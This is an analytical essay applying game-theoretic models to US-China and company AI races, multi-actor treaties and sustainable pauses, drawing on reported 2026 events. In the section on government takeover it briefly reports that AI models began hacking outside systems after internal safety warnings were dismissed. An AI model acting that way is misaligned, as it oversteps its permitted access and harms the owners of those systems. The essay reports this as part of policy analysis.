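The international game can end in four ways. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common ones. Companies may adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere, as Apple did when it put the EU's required charging port on iPhones worldwide. Or countries may insist on their own rules even if this splits the market. The result depends on how far governments' preferences diverge and how much companies lose by making separate products. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments care too much about leading to let others write the rules. In a ProMarket article, they add that the greatest risk is that companies will get weak rules adopted everywhere.

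The framework has no numerical payoffs, so its forecast of fragmentation rests on a judgement about what governments value rather than on solving the game. The order of moves is more useful for analyzing the RAND example. If a company could move its accelerated research to a third country, a ban would leave Washington exposed to the same danger with less control over the company. A government that expected this might decide not to regulate at all. But Lancieri and colleagues point out that evasion is expensive for companies with large physical assets, which a state can seize. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, so an AI company's threat to leave the United States is less believable than a gambling website's.

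### American companies acting for themselves in 2026

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon used two separate legal designations to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s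 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the appeals ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's victory was limited, because it had wanted to use Claude on its own terms and ended up restricting Claude's use. In a two-state table, the United States receives all of A if an American company builds AGI first. In practice, the military part of A depends on whether that company, or a replacement, will supply the technology on terms the government accepts. The dispute was also about how the technology could be used, rather than how fast it should be developed, so neither "restrain" nor "accelerate" describes what either side wanted.

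The US government took a softer approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

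A Chinese official using a payoff table with only the two states as players might see the accord as an American step towards caution. Whether it changes anything depends on six companies, any of which could fall short of its terms without breaking a law. But the accord is weak evidence that Washington can't direct its companies, since Washington may not have wanted to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. A government that prefers to race would have little reason to demand more.

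Some of the pressure for a slowdown has come from inside the companies. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

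The companies would face their part of that problem even if China had no AI industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. A two-state table leaves out this domestic race, and it has no move for people who ask their own government to change the game they are in. The letter is weaker evidence of what the companies would do, because it asked for tools to make a slowdown possible rather than for a slowdown itself, and signing it required little.

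Amodei went further in November by proposing a law. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, had raised a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after Amodei's September essay. Karpf welcomed the warning about commercial races but noted that Anthropic was winning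 this one, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Sacks's charge would be stronger if the rules burdened Anthropic less than its rivals. A large company can afford testing and paperwork more easily than a small one, which supports him. But the waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. Anthropic accepted the 14-day wait before any law required its rivals to do the same, which is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. That wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose.

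Companies can also lobby in the opposite direction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of a race persists partly because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability. Parekh describes Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, so there is no single industry view to add to the payoff table.

Lobbying matters in the model because governments get some of their estimates from companies. With c at 60 and x at 0.3, Washington needs 20% confidence in Chinese restraint before it will restrain itself. If a company persuades officials that x is 0.1, their estimate of g doubles to 24 and the confidence they need rises to 40%. A government that was 30% confident would then switch from restraining to accelerating. An analyst using a two-state table would see the change in American policy but not the company's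 role in causing it.

### Whether governments take over when the stakes are clear

A serious argument for leaving companies out of the model is that a company close to decisive power would threaten its own government, which could use courts, police and the army against it. On this view, states tolerate independent companies only while AI looks like an ordinary industry, and will take control before the most important decisions.

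The US government can act quickly enough that a company has considerable freedom one month and very little the next. Trump delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Only weeks later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that the company could not identify its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The suspension lasted several weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported, and officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both companies obeyed these orders, which were expensive.

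These orders governed who could use finished models. It is harder for a government to control work inside a company when it doesn't know about that work, and "once the stakes are clear" assumes that officials find out in time. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If officials learn of a danger only after it causes harm, they are too late to prevent that harm, though punishing the company may deter future ones. The American order also didn't bind foreign competitors. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day, under a licence that let anyone download it.

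The argument is therefore strong for releases, exports and sales, which officials can see and stop, but much weaker for what a company does privately with its own models. A government takeover would make the unitary-actor assumption more accurate, but it would make restraint more likely only if the government preferred restraint.

### How independent Chinese companies are

Beijing has strong means of controlling companies. Lancieri and colleagues note that it gives certain data about Chinese citizens only to companies aligned with its outlook. Google and Meta could refuse its rules by leaving China, but the threat to leave is much weaker from a Chinese company whose staff, customers and data centres are there.

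Chinese companies still have commercial aims of their own. Z.ai marketed its new model by promising access without borders, and the orders for Nvidia's H200 chips also suggest commercial aims. But neither case shows a company defying a direct order from Beijing. A company that kept training after Beijing told it to stop would be much better evidence, but outsiders might never hear of it. *China's AI Policies* calls market structure one of the most conspicuous differences between the two countries' AI industries, and warns against judging one country by measures that suit the other. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that the two governments have equal control over their companies.

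When governments differ in their control over companies, an agreement can fail because the government with more control won't restrain. Suppose both governments sincerely intend to restrain, and each knows it. Both also think that Beijing has a 90% chance of making its companies comply, and Washington only 15%. With c at 60 and g at 12, each government needs at least 20% confidence that the other side's companies will comply. Washington is willing to restrain, but Beijing is not, because it doubts that Washington can control American companies. These percentages are only illustrative, and Beijing's control might really be the weaker of the two, so an analyst should run the model both ways.

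### When a firm needs its own moves

A firm should be a player if its best choice differs from its government's and it can either act on that choice before the government stops it or withhold something the government needs. To check the first condition, the analyst compares the firm's share of g with q times its share of c, then compares g with qc for the government. The second condition depends on how quickly officials could detect a breach, what penalties they could impose, and whether the government has another supplier.

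If either condition fails, the analyst can treat the firm as a constraint on the state by removing options the state can't enforce, or by subtracting the cost of enforcement from the state's payoff for restraining. With c at 20, for example, an enforcement cost of 10 would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, just as an expected loss of 10 from carefully built AGI would.

A company can be a constraint in one model and a player in another. After the June order, an analyst studying public releases could reasonably treat Anthropic as a constraint on Washington. In a model of how fast companies use their own unreleased AI to build its successors, Anthropic should be a player unless officials can see that work and stop it.

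## Counting more than two actors

A deal between the US and Chinese governments can fail because a company doesn't comply, or because of a third country that neither government controls. Abraham and colleagues left games with more than two players to future work, but their example is easy to extend.

Suppose n actors each choose between restraint and acceleration, and a single accelerating actor is enough to impose the shared cost c on everyone. As in the two-country game, an actor that accelerates gains g and adds to the danger only if all the others restrain. If it gives each of the others the same probability q of restraining, and their choices are independent, the chance that they all restrain is q multiplied by itself n − 1 times. The actor therefore restrains if

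qⁿ⁻¹ × c > g.

With c at 60 and g at 12, the chance that all the others restrain has to exceed 20%. An actor with one rival needs to be 20% sure of that rival, as before, but an actor with two rivals needs to be about 45% sure of each, since 0.45 times 0.45 is about 0.2.

| Number of actors | q needed if choices are independent | q needed if the others move together half the time | q needed if the others always move together |
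|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last two columns matter because governments do not really choose independently. They read the same inspection reports and react to the same accidents, and many would leave a treaty if a large member did. The number of actors matters less when their choices are more strongly correlated.

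The formula also keeps g at 12, although an actor with ten rivals gains less from accelerating than an actor with one. One way to let g vary is to model the race as a lottery in which an accelerating actor holds seven tickets and a restrained one holds three. With two actors, this gives the same 70% and 30% odds as before. With eleven, the first to accelerate raises its chance of winning from 9% to 19%, so g is about 6 instead of 12. The confidence it needs in each rival then falls from 85% to 78%, which is still far above 20%.

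Extra actors can even turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If c were 10, two actors would be in a prisoner's dilemma because g is 12, but eleven actors in the lottery would be in a stag hunt because g is only 6. Each of the eleven would still have to be about 94% sure of every other actor before restraining itself. In this model, a large group can more easily keep an agreement that everyone expects to last, but creating that expectation is much harder.

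### How many have to join before restraint pays

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. It examines k, the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if everyone else keeps defecting. Those outside the group free-ride and gain even more.

In the extended RAND example, k equals n because a single accelerating actor causes the entire loss. Other problems require less cooperation. If shipowners want a lighthouse, a group large enough to share the cost can build it, however many others use the light for free. Whaling requires more cooperation than the lighthouse, because if enough boats hunt without limit, no group of restrained whalers can gain.

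AI danger might also increase with each actor that accelerates. Suppose there are six actors in the lottery, the winner gets 100 and the others get 40, and each actor that accelerates lowers everyone's payoff by 2.

| Number restraining | Payoff to each that restrains | Payoff to each that accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 38.0 |
| 2 | 37.3 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| 6 | 50.0 | – |

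If only two actors restrain themselves, they are worse off than if nobody did, but three are better off, so k is 3. By leaving, a member of that group of three could still get 44.4 instead of 40, and a member of a group of all six could get 57.1 instead of 50. The group therefore needs a way to keep its members from leaving, and needs it more as it grows.

Payments between members can make joining worthwhile for a holdout. When five actors restrain and one holds out, the holdout would lose 7.1 by joining, while the other five would gain 3.8 each. If each of the five paid it 1.5, all six would be better off. The payments would have to stop if the holdout accelerated again, and they would give the other members a reason to threaten to leave.

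Schelling also showed that a game with many players can become a two-by-two game if the players form two blocs. If the six actors form two blocs of three, each member gets 50 when both blocs restrain and 38 when both accelerate. When only one bloc accelerates, its members get 48 and the others get 40. Restraint is therefore the better choice for each bloc whatever the other does, although acceleration was the better choice for each actor on its own. An analyst who models two alliances as two players assumes that each alliance can discipline its members, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

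*A Theory of International Co-operation* uses a prisoner's dilemma with many countries to work out how many can keep a treaty that nobody outside it enforces. The limit ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200, depending on the problem. A treaty among around 200 countries can hold without outside enforcement only when the gains from cooperating are small, so if the gains from slowing AI are large, the model implies that a treaty this broad would not hold.

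In a stag hunt, a coalition can also change what outsiders want to do. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) describes the smallest coalition that could tip everyone else from a bad equilibrium to a good one. This threshold can differ from k. For example, three of the six actors above would gain by restraining together, but the other three would still prefer to accelerate.

### Whether more competitors make a race riskier

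So far, each actor has had only two choices, but developers can choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 0.2. The model also includes enmity, which measures how bad a team thinks it would be if a rival succeeded.

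Suppose enmity is at its maximum, meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and ability varies between 0 and 1. If no team knows how able it or its rivals are, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams also always raises the danger if everyone's ability is public. When each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can make the race safer, provided ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

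*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

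The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (quoted in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore raise this risk in an industry with few firms.

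Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. He found that recklessness is worst with two players and falls as more join. In his model the risk depends only on the most reckless player, so anyone more careful than that reduces their own chance of winning without making the world safer. All players therefore end up equally reckless. With more players, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for the player who caused it. In one of his examples, where a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the risk is about 7% with two players and 3% with ten.

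These figures describe the safest equilibrium. In the model, it is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless. Polborn relies on an earlier argument that players in games like this settle on the best equilibrium. That is easier to believe of two players than of ten, because each of the ten would have to trust nine others.

Whether merging AI companies would make the race safer therefore depends on which mechanism is stronger. If new rivals cause companies to move staff and computing power from safety to speed, the 2026 model is the better guide. The 2025 model is better if companies barely respond to an extra rival because its entry hardly changes their chance of winning. Researchers could test this by checking how companies' safety spending changed after a strong competitor entered, though companies seldom publish such figures.

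Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush to deploy AI to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait so they can learn from rivals' experiments without paying for them.

### What rivals lose to a bystander

If the United States and China showed restraint while an equally capable third country accelerated, the third country would hold 7 of the 13 lottery tickets, a 54% chance of reaching AGI first. The United States and China would each have a 23% chance. No third country is equally capable today, so the actual danger is smaller, but both governments would have to consider who might catch up during a long slowdown.

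A bystander can also make cooperation between rivals easier. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to the United States and 14 to China, and the United States cares only about gaining more than its average rival. If China is the only rival, the United States refuses, because it would gain 4 less than China. If a third country outside the deal is also a rival and gains nothing, the average rival gains 7 and the United States accepts. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed more generally that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. A two-player model may therefore exaggerate how much this concern hinders an AI agreement.

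In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argued that concerns about relative gains can keep obstructing cooperation as the number of states grows. His argument assumes that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute ones, and that the number of states usually rises because one breaks up. The second assumption doesn't fit AI well, since a new competitor usually arrives when a country or company builds up its own capacity.

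A third country can have a lot of influence without building the best AI, as the market for chipmaking equipment shows. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2022, American suppliers risked losing sales to Dutch and Japanese ones. In 2023, after American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan introduced controls too.

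When companies in several countries can supply the same equipment, blocking exports requires every one of those governments to refuse. If two allies each had a 90% chance of keeping their controls, and their choices were independent, the chance that both would keep them is 81%. For ASML's most advanced machines, the Dutch government can block exports alone. These decisions affect x, the chance that the United States would still reach AGI first if it alone exercised restraint, but the RAND table does not include the allied governments that make them.

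### One refusal among 128

In November 2026, countries met in Geneva under a UN weapons convention to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus. Citing the Guardian, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that more than 100 states wanted a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead asked countries to work out, again by consensus, an instrument that may have no legal force. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

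Stanciuc attributes the treaty's failure to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. On either account, a payoff table with only the United States and China would have left out Russia, a country that blocked the treaty.

A consensus rule requires every member to agree. Even if each of the 128 independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only 28%. A majority can avoid a veto by negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the resulting treaty. Whether a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be worth having depends on k and on whether the group could reach k without the largest military powers.

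The British prime minister's office said in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a broader forum that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain can't make either power restrain itself, but the compact could make governments' choices less independent if it led them to expect the same behaviour from one another. In the example with eleven actors, that would greatly reduce the trust each one needs, though it would help only if the game is a stag hunt.

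### When two players are enough

Defenders of the two-player model usually argue that the computing power and talent needed for the most advanced AI are concentrated in the United States and China. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects to this concentration but agrees that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed.

Schelling's more precise condition is that an analyst can leave other actors out if two organised groups can take everyone else's behaviour for granted. In the RAND example, let r be the chance that some third actor brings on the shared cost anyway. If that chance is independent of what the two rivals do, each restrains when q × (1 − r) × 60 exceeds 12. With r at 0.1, the confidence q that each rival needs in the other rises only from 20% to 22%, so a two-player model is adequate. With r at 0.5, it rises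 to 40%, and once r reaches 0.8, no amount of trust between the rivals justifies restraint.

The two-player model is therefore most useful for questions about the near future, such as which country will reach AGI first or whether the United States and China would both keep to a short pause. It is much less useful for analyzing export controls that depend on allies or treaties that need many signatures. Modeling a slowdown that lasts years also requires more players, because others could catch up, perhaps by building on models that anyone can download.

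## Letting payoffs change over time

During a slowdown that lasts years, two governments can react to each other, which a static table doesn't allow. A government can look at satellite pictures of a rival's data centres before deciding what to do, and can stop cooperating if the rival cheats. After an accident, officials may learn that the harm to both sides is larger than they thought. Some steps can't be undone. For example, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back. The payoffs themselves also change as the technology improves, so a table that was right when two countries signed an agreement may be wrong a year later.

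Time can even change which game the players are in. In the race that subjects played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round was a deadlock, and the race as a whole was a dilemma only because risk built up over the rounds.

### RAND's repeated race

Abraham and colleagues repeat the choice between restraining and accelerating in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it does arrive, the countries get the payoffs from the original table and the game ends. If it doesn't, they collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play another round. Each country's interim return is C if both restrain and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. (The capital C has nothing to do with the shared cost c.)

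In the simplest version, each country picks one strategy and keeps to it until AGI arrives. A country whose rival restrains then compares two amounts. By accelerating, it gains g − c once, when AGI arrives. By restraining, it gains C − F in every round before that. The average number of such rounds is p/(1 − p), which is nine when p is 0.9 and one when p is 0.5. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

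((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F.

With g = 12, c = 5 and C − F = 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma because g exceeds c. At p = 0.9, the left side is 7/9, or about 0.78, which is below 1, so restraint holds. At p = 0.5, the left side is 7, which is above 1, so restraint fails. The threshold is p = 0.875, at which the countries expect seven interim rounds.

This result depends on C being larger than F, meaning that a restrained country earns more in the meantime than one that accelerates alone. That could happen if hurried products failed expensively, but the opposite is at least as plausible, because a country that hurries may have better AI to sell. Suppose C − F is −1 and c is 20, which makes the one-shot game a stag hunt. At p = 0.5, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium. At p = 0.9 it isn't, because a country that accelerates gains one point in each of nine rounds, which outweighs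 the 8 points it loses at the end. Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but a high p helps only if C exceeds F.

p also has the same value in the model whatever the countries do. In the model, accelerating changes who is likely to build AGI first but doesn't make AGI arrive sooner, so the model can't show how much time a slowdown would gain.

### What the threat of punishment adds

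Countries that can remember past rounds can also use strategies such as grim trigger, in which a country restrains until its rival accelerates and then accelerates in every later round. The threat is believable in the RAND example because accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival.

Suppose the interim returns are all equal, so that only AGI matters. A country that breaks the agreement has better odds than its rival for one round, until the rival responds. This is worth g only if AGI arrives in that round, which has a probability of 1 − p. But the country also starts a race that will cost it c whenever AGI arrives. RAND's condition for restraint then reduces to

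(1 − p)g < c.

With g at 12 and c at 5, a country gains 1.2 by cheating at p = 0.9. That is less than c, so restraint holds in what was a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.5, the gain is 6 and restraint fails. Punishment deters less as p falls because AGI is more likely to arrive in the round in which a country cheats, ending the game before the country can be punished.

A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any month. Restraint requires p to be above 7/12, or about 0.58, so it can last if noticing and responding take ten months (p = 0.60) but not eleven (p = 0.57). If the monthly chance rises to 20%, the countries have only two months to notice and respond. An inspection system that was fast enough when AGI seemed distant could therefore become too slow, even if it works as quickly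 as before.

If both countries know when that moment will come, the agreement may fail long before then. Suppose they know that p will fall from 0.9 to 0.5 on a certain date and stay there. After that date they will race. In the last round before the fall, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation fails in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The agreement can survive if the date is uncertain. If p has a 10% chance of falling in each round, both countries still hold back until it falls.

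The folk theorem for repeated games shows that players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects, provided they care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end. They can also sustain many other patterns, including permanent mutual defection, so the theorem doesn't show that cooperation is likely.

### Racing ahead of safety research

The danger is the same in every round of RAND's version, but it can change over time in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed s, which is slower than the speed of a racing firm. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, disaster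 can strike at any time, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh first look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current state (the two firms' capabilities and the level of safety) and neither firm could do better by changing its strategy from any state. They test two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at top speed. In the pacing pattern, tied firms move at the speed of safety research, first pausing to let it catch up if they are somewhat ahead. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while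 the leader chooses when to wait for it.

Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, h. This is the constant level of risk that would make racing as profitable as it is under the real, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| h below (1 − s)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| h between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| h above (1 − s)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

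The factor 1 − s is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. When both firms speed up, each gains only α − β, because its rival's progress takes away part of the benefit. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full α. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium at levels of risk where both firms would be better off pacing.

If s is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples with these values, h is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by waiting for the rival to catch up before racing again, but 0.3448 by racing at once. So it races, although both firms would prefer that they both pace. The middle row of the table is therefore a stag hunt played continuously.

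Cooperation emerges more easily when the risk is higher, when safety research is faster, and when firms care more about future profits. It also depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader races forever even under the pacing pattern, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. A slowdown that the firms could have sustained early may therefore be impossible later.

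Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret before deploying them. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if this lag is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. Firms need to watch each other more closely when the technology is less dangerous, because the danger of a race then does less to deter cheating.

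The model leaves out some effects that matter for policy. In the model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can't use a pause to do more of it. The firms also count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Firms in this model can restart whenever they like. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had earlier studied a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the profit from continuing alone. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Even if they learn fairly quickly, each firm would prefer to stop second.

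### How long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the follower catches up, so it would need 12 months, rather than six, to reach a leader that had stopped.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. A follower that started cheating later would therefore catch up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

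Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 in a race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. Inspectors deter cheating if they have at least a 32% chance of detecting it in time, because a country that cheats can then expect only about 2.5, no more than it gets by keeping to the pause. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to inspect more intensively to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more money.

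| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, inspections cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race. The pause could last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it could never begin if they cost twice as much. Even at the original cost, the pause could never begin if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

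These dates depend on payoffs Gan chose for illustration, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's example, though, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

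Greater danger can make Gan's pause harder to sustain. In the scenario behind the technical part of Gan's model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join a race, as in the game of chicken, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable. The pause is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

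### How fast the lead changes

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how quickly an input can change. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. The newer estimate treats an open model as caught up once it is not significantly worse than an earlier closed model. If the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months.

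Open-weight models' lag on any given day depends on who has just released a model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

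The measurements differ even on whether the gap has grown or shrunk. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1. It puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. For cybersecurity skills, Barry estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

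A shorter lag reduces A − B because the country that comes second waits less time for similar technology. Suppose each month of a lead is worth 10 points. A six-month lead then gives the original A − B of 60, and with x at 0.3, g is 12. A lag of 64 days makes A − B about 21 and g about 4.2, while a lag of 93 days makes them about 31 and 6.1. With c at 5, the game would have been a stag hunt on 4 November and a prisoner's dilemma on 3 December, even though neither government's views had changed. A modeller should therefore use an average over several release cycles and check whether other plausible lags would change the game.

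A shorter lag can also lower x, because a rival close behind can more easily overtake a country that restrains. If A − B fell from 60 to 30 while x fell from 0.3 to 0.1, g would still be 12. In Gan's model, a closer rival also leaves less time to respond to cheating. So we can't conclude from a shrinking lag alone that cooperation has become easier.

All these figures describe ordinary AI products. If AGI greatly sped up research, a three-month lead might be worth far more than it is today.

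### What the extra detail costs

RAND's repeated version adds p and four interim returns to the values in the static table. Gan's technical model has more than twenty inputs and fitted values, not counting the two countries' payoffs. Companies' revenues might give a rough idea of the interim returns, but nobody can measure the chance that AGI arrives next quarter, or how much a future inspection would cost per cheat detected.

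The extra numbers also don't usually produce a single prediction. Even when restraint could last, mutual racing is also an equilibrium under RAND's grim trigger, in Gan's model, and in the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. These models are better for ruling out restraint than for predicting it. For example, if g is 12, c is 5 and p is 0.5, grim trigger can't sustain an agreement even between governments that trust each other completely.

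The most useful addition is often just the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Inspectors could estimate this from exercises and past cases.

A static table is enough when neither side can respond before the outcome is settled, as with a secret project that finishes before anyone discovers it. It is also enough in RAND's fixed-strategy version if C equals F, because the condition for restraint is then c > g, whatever the value of p.

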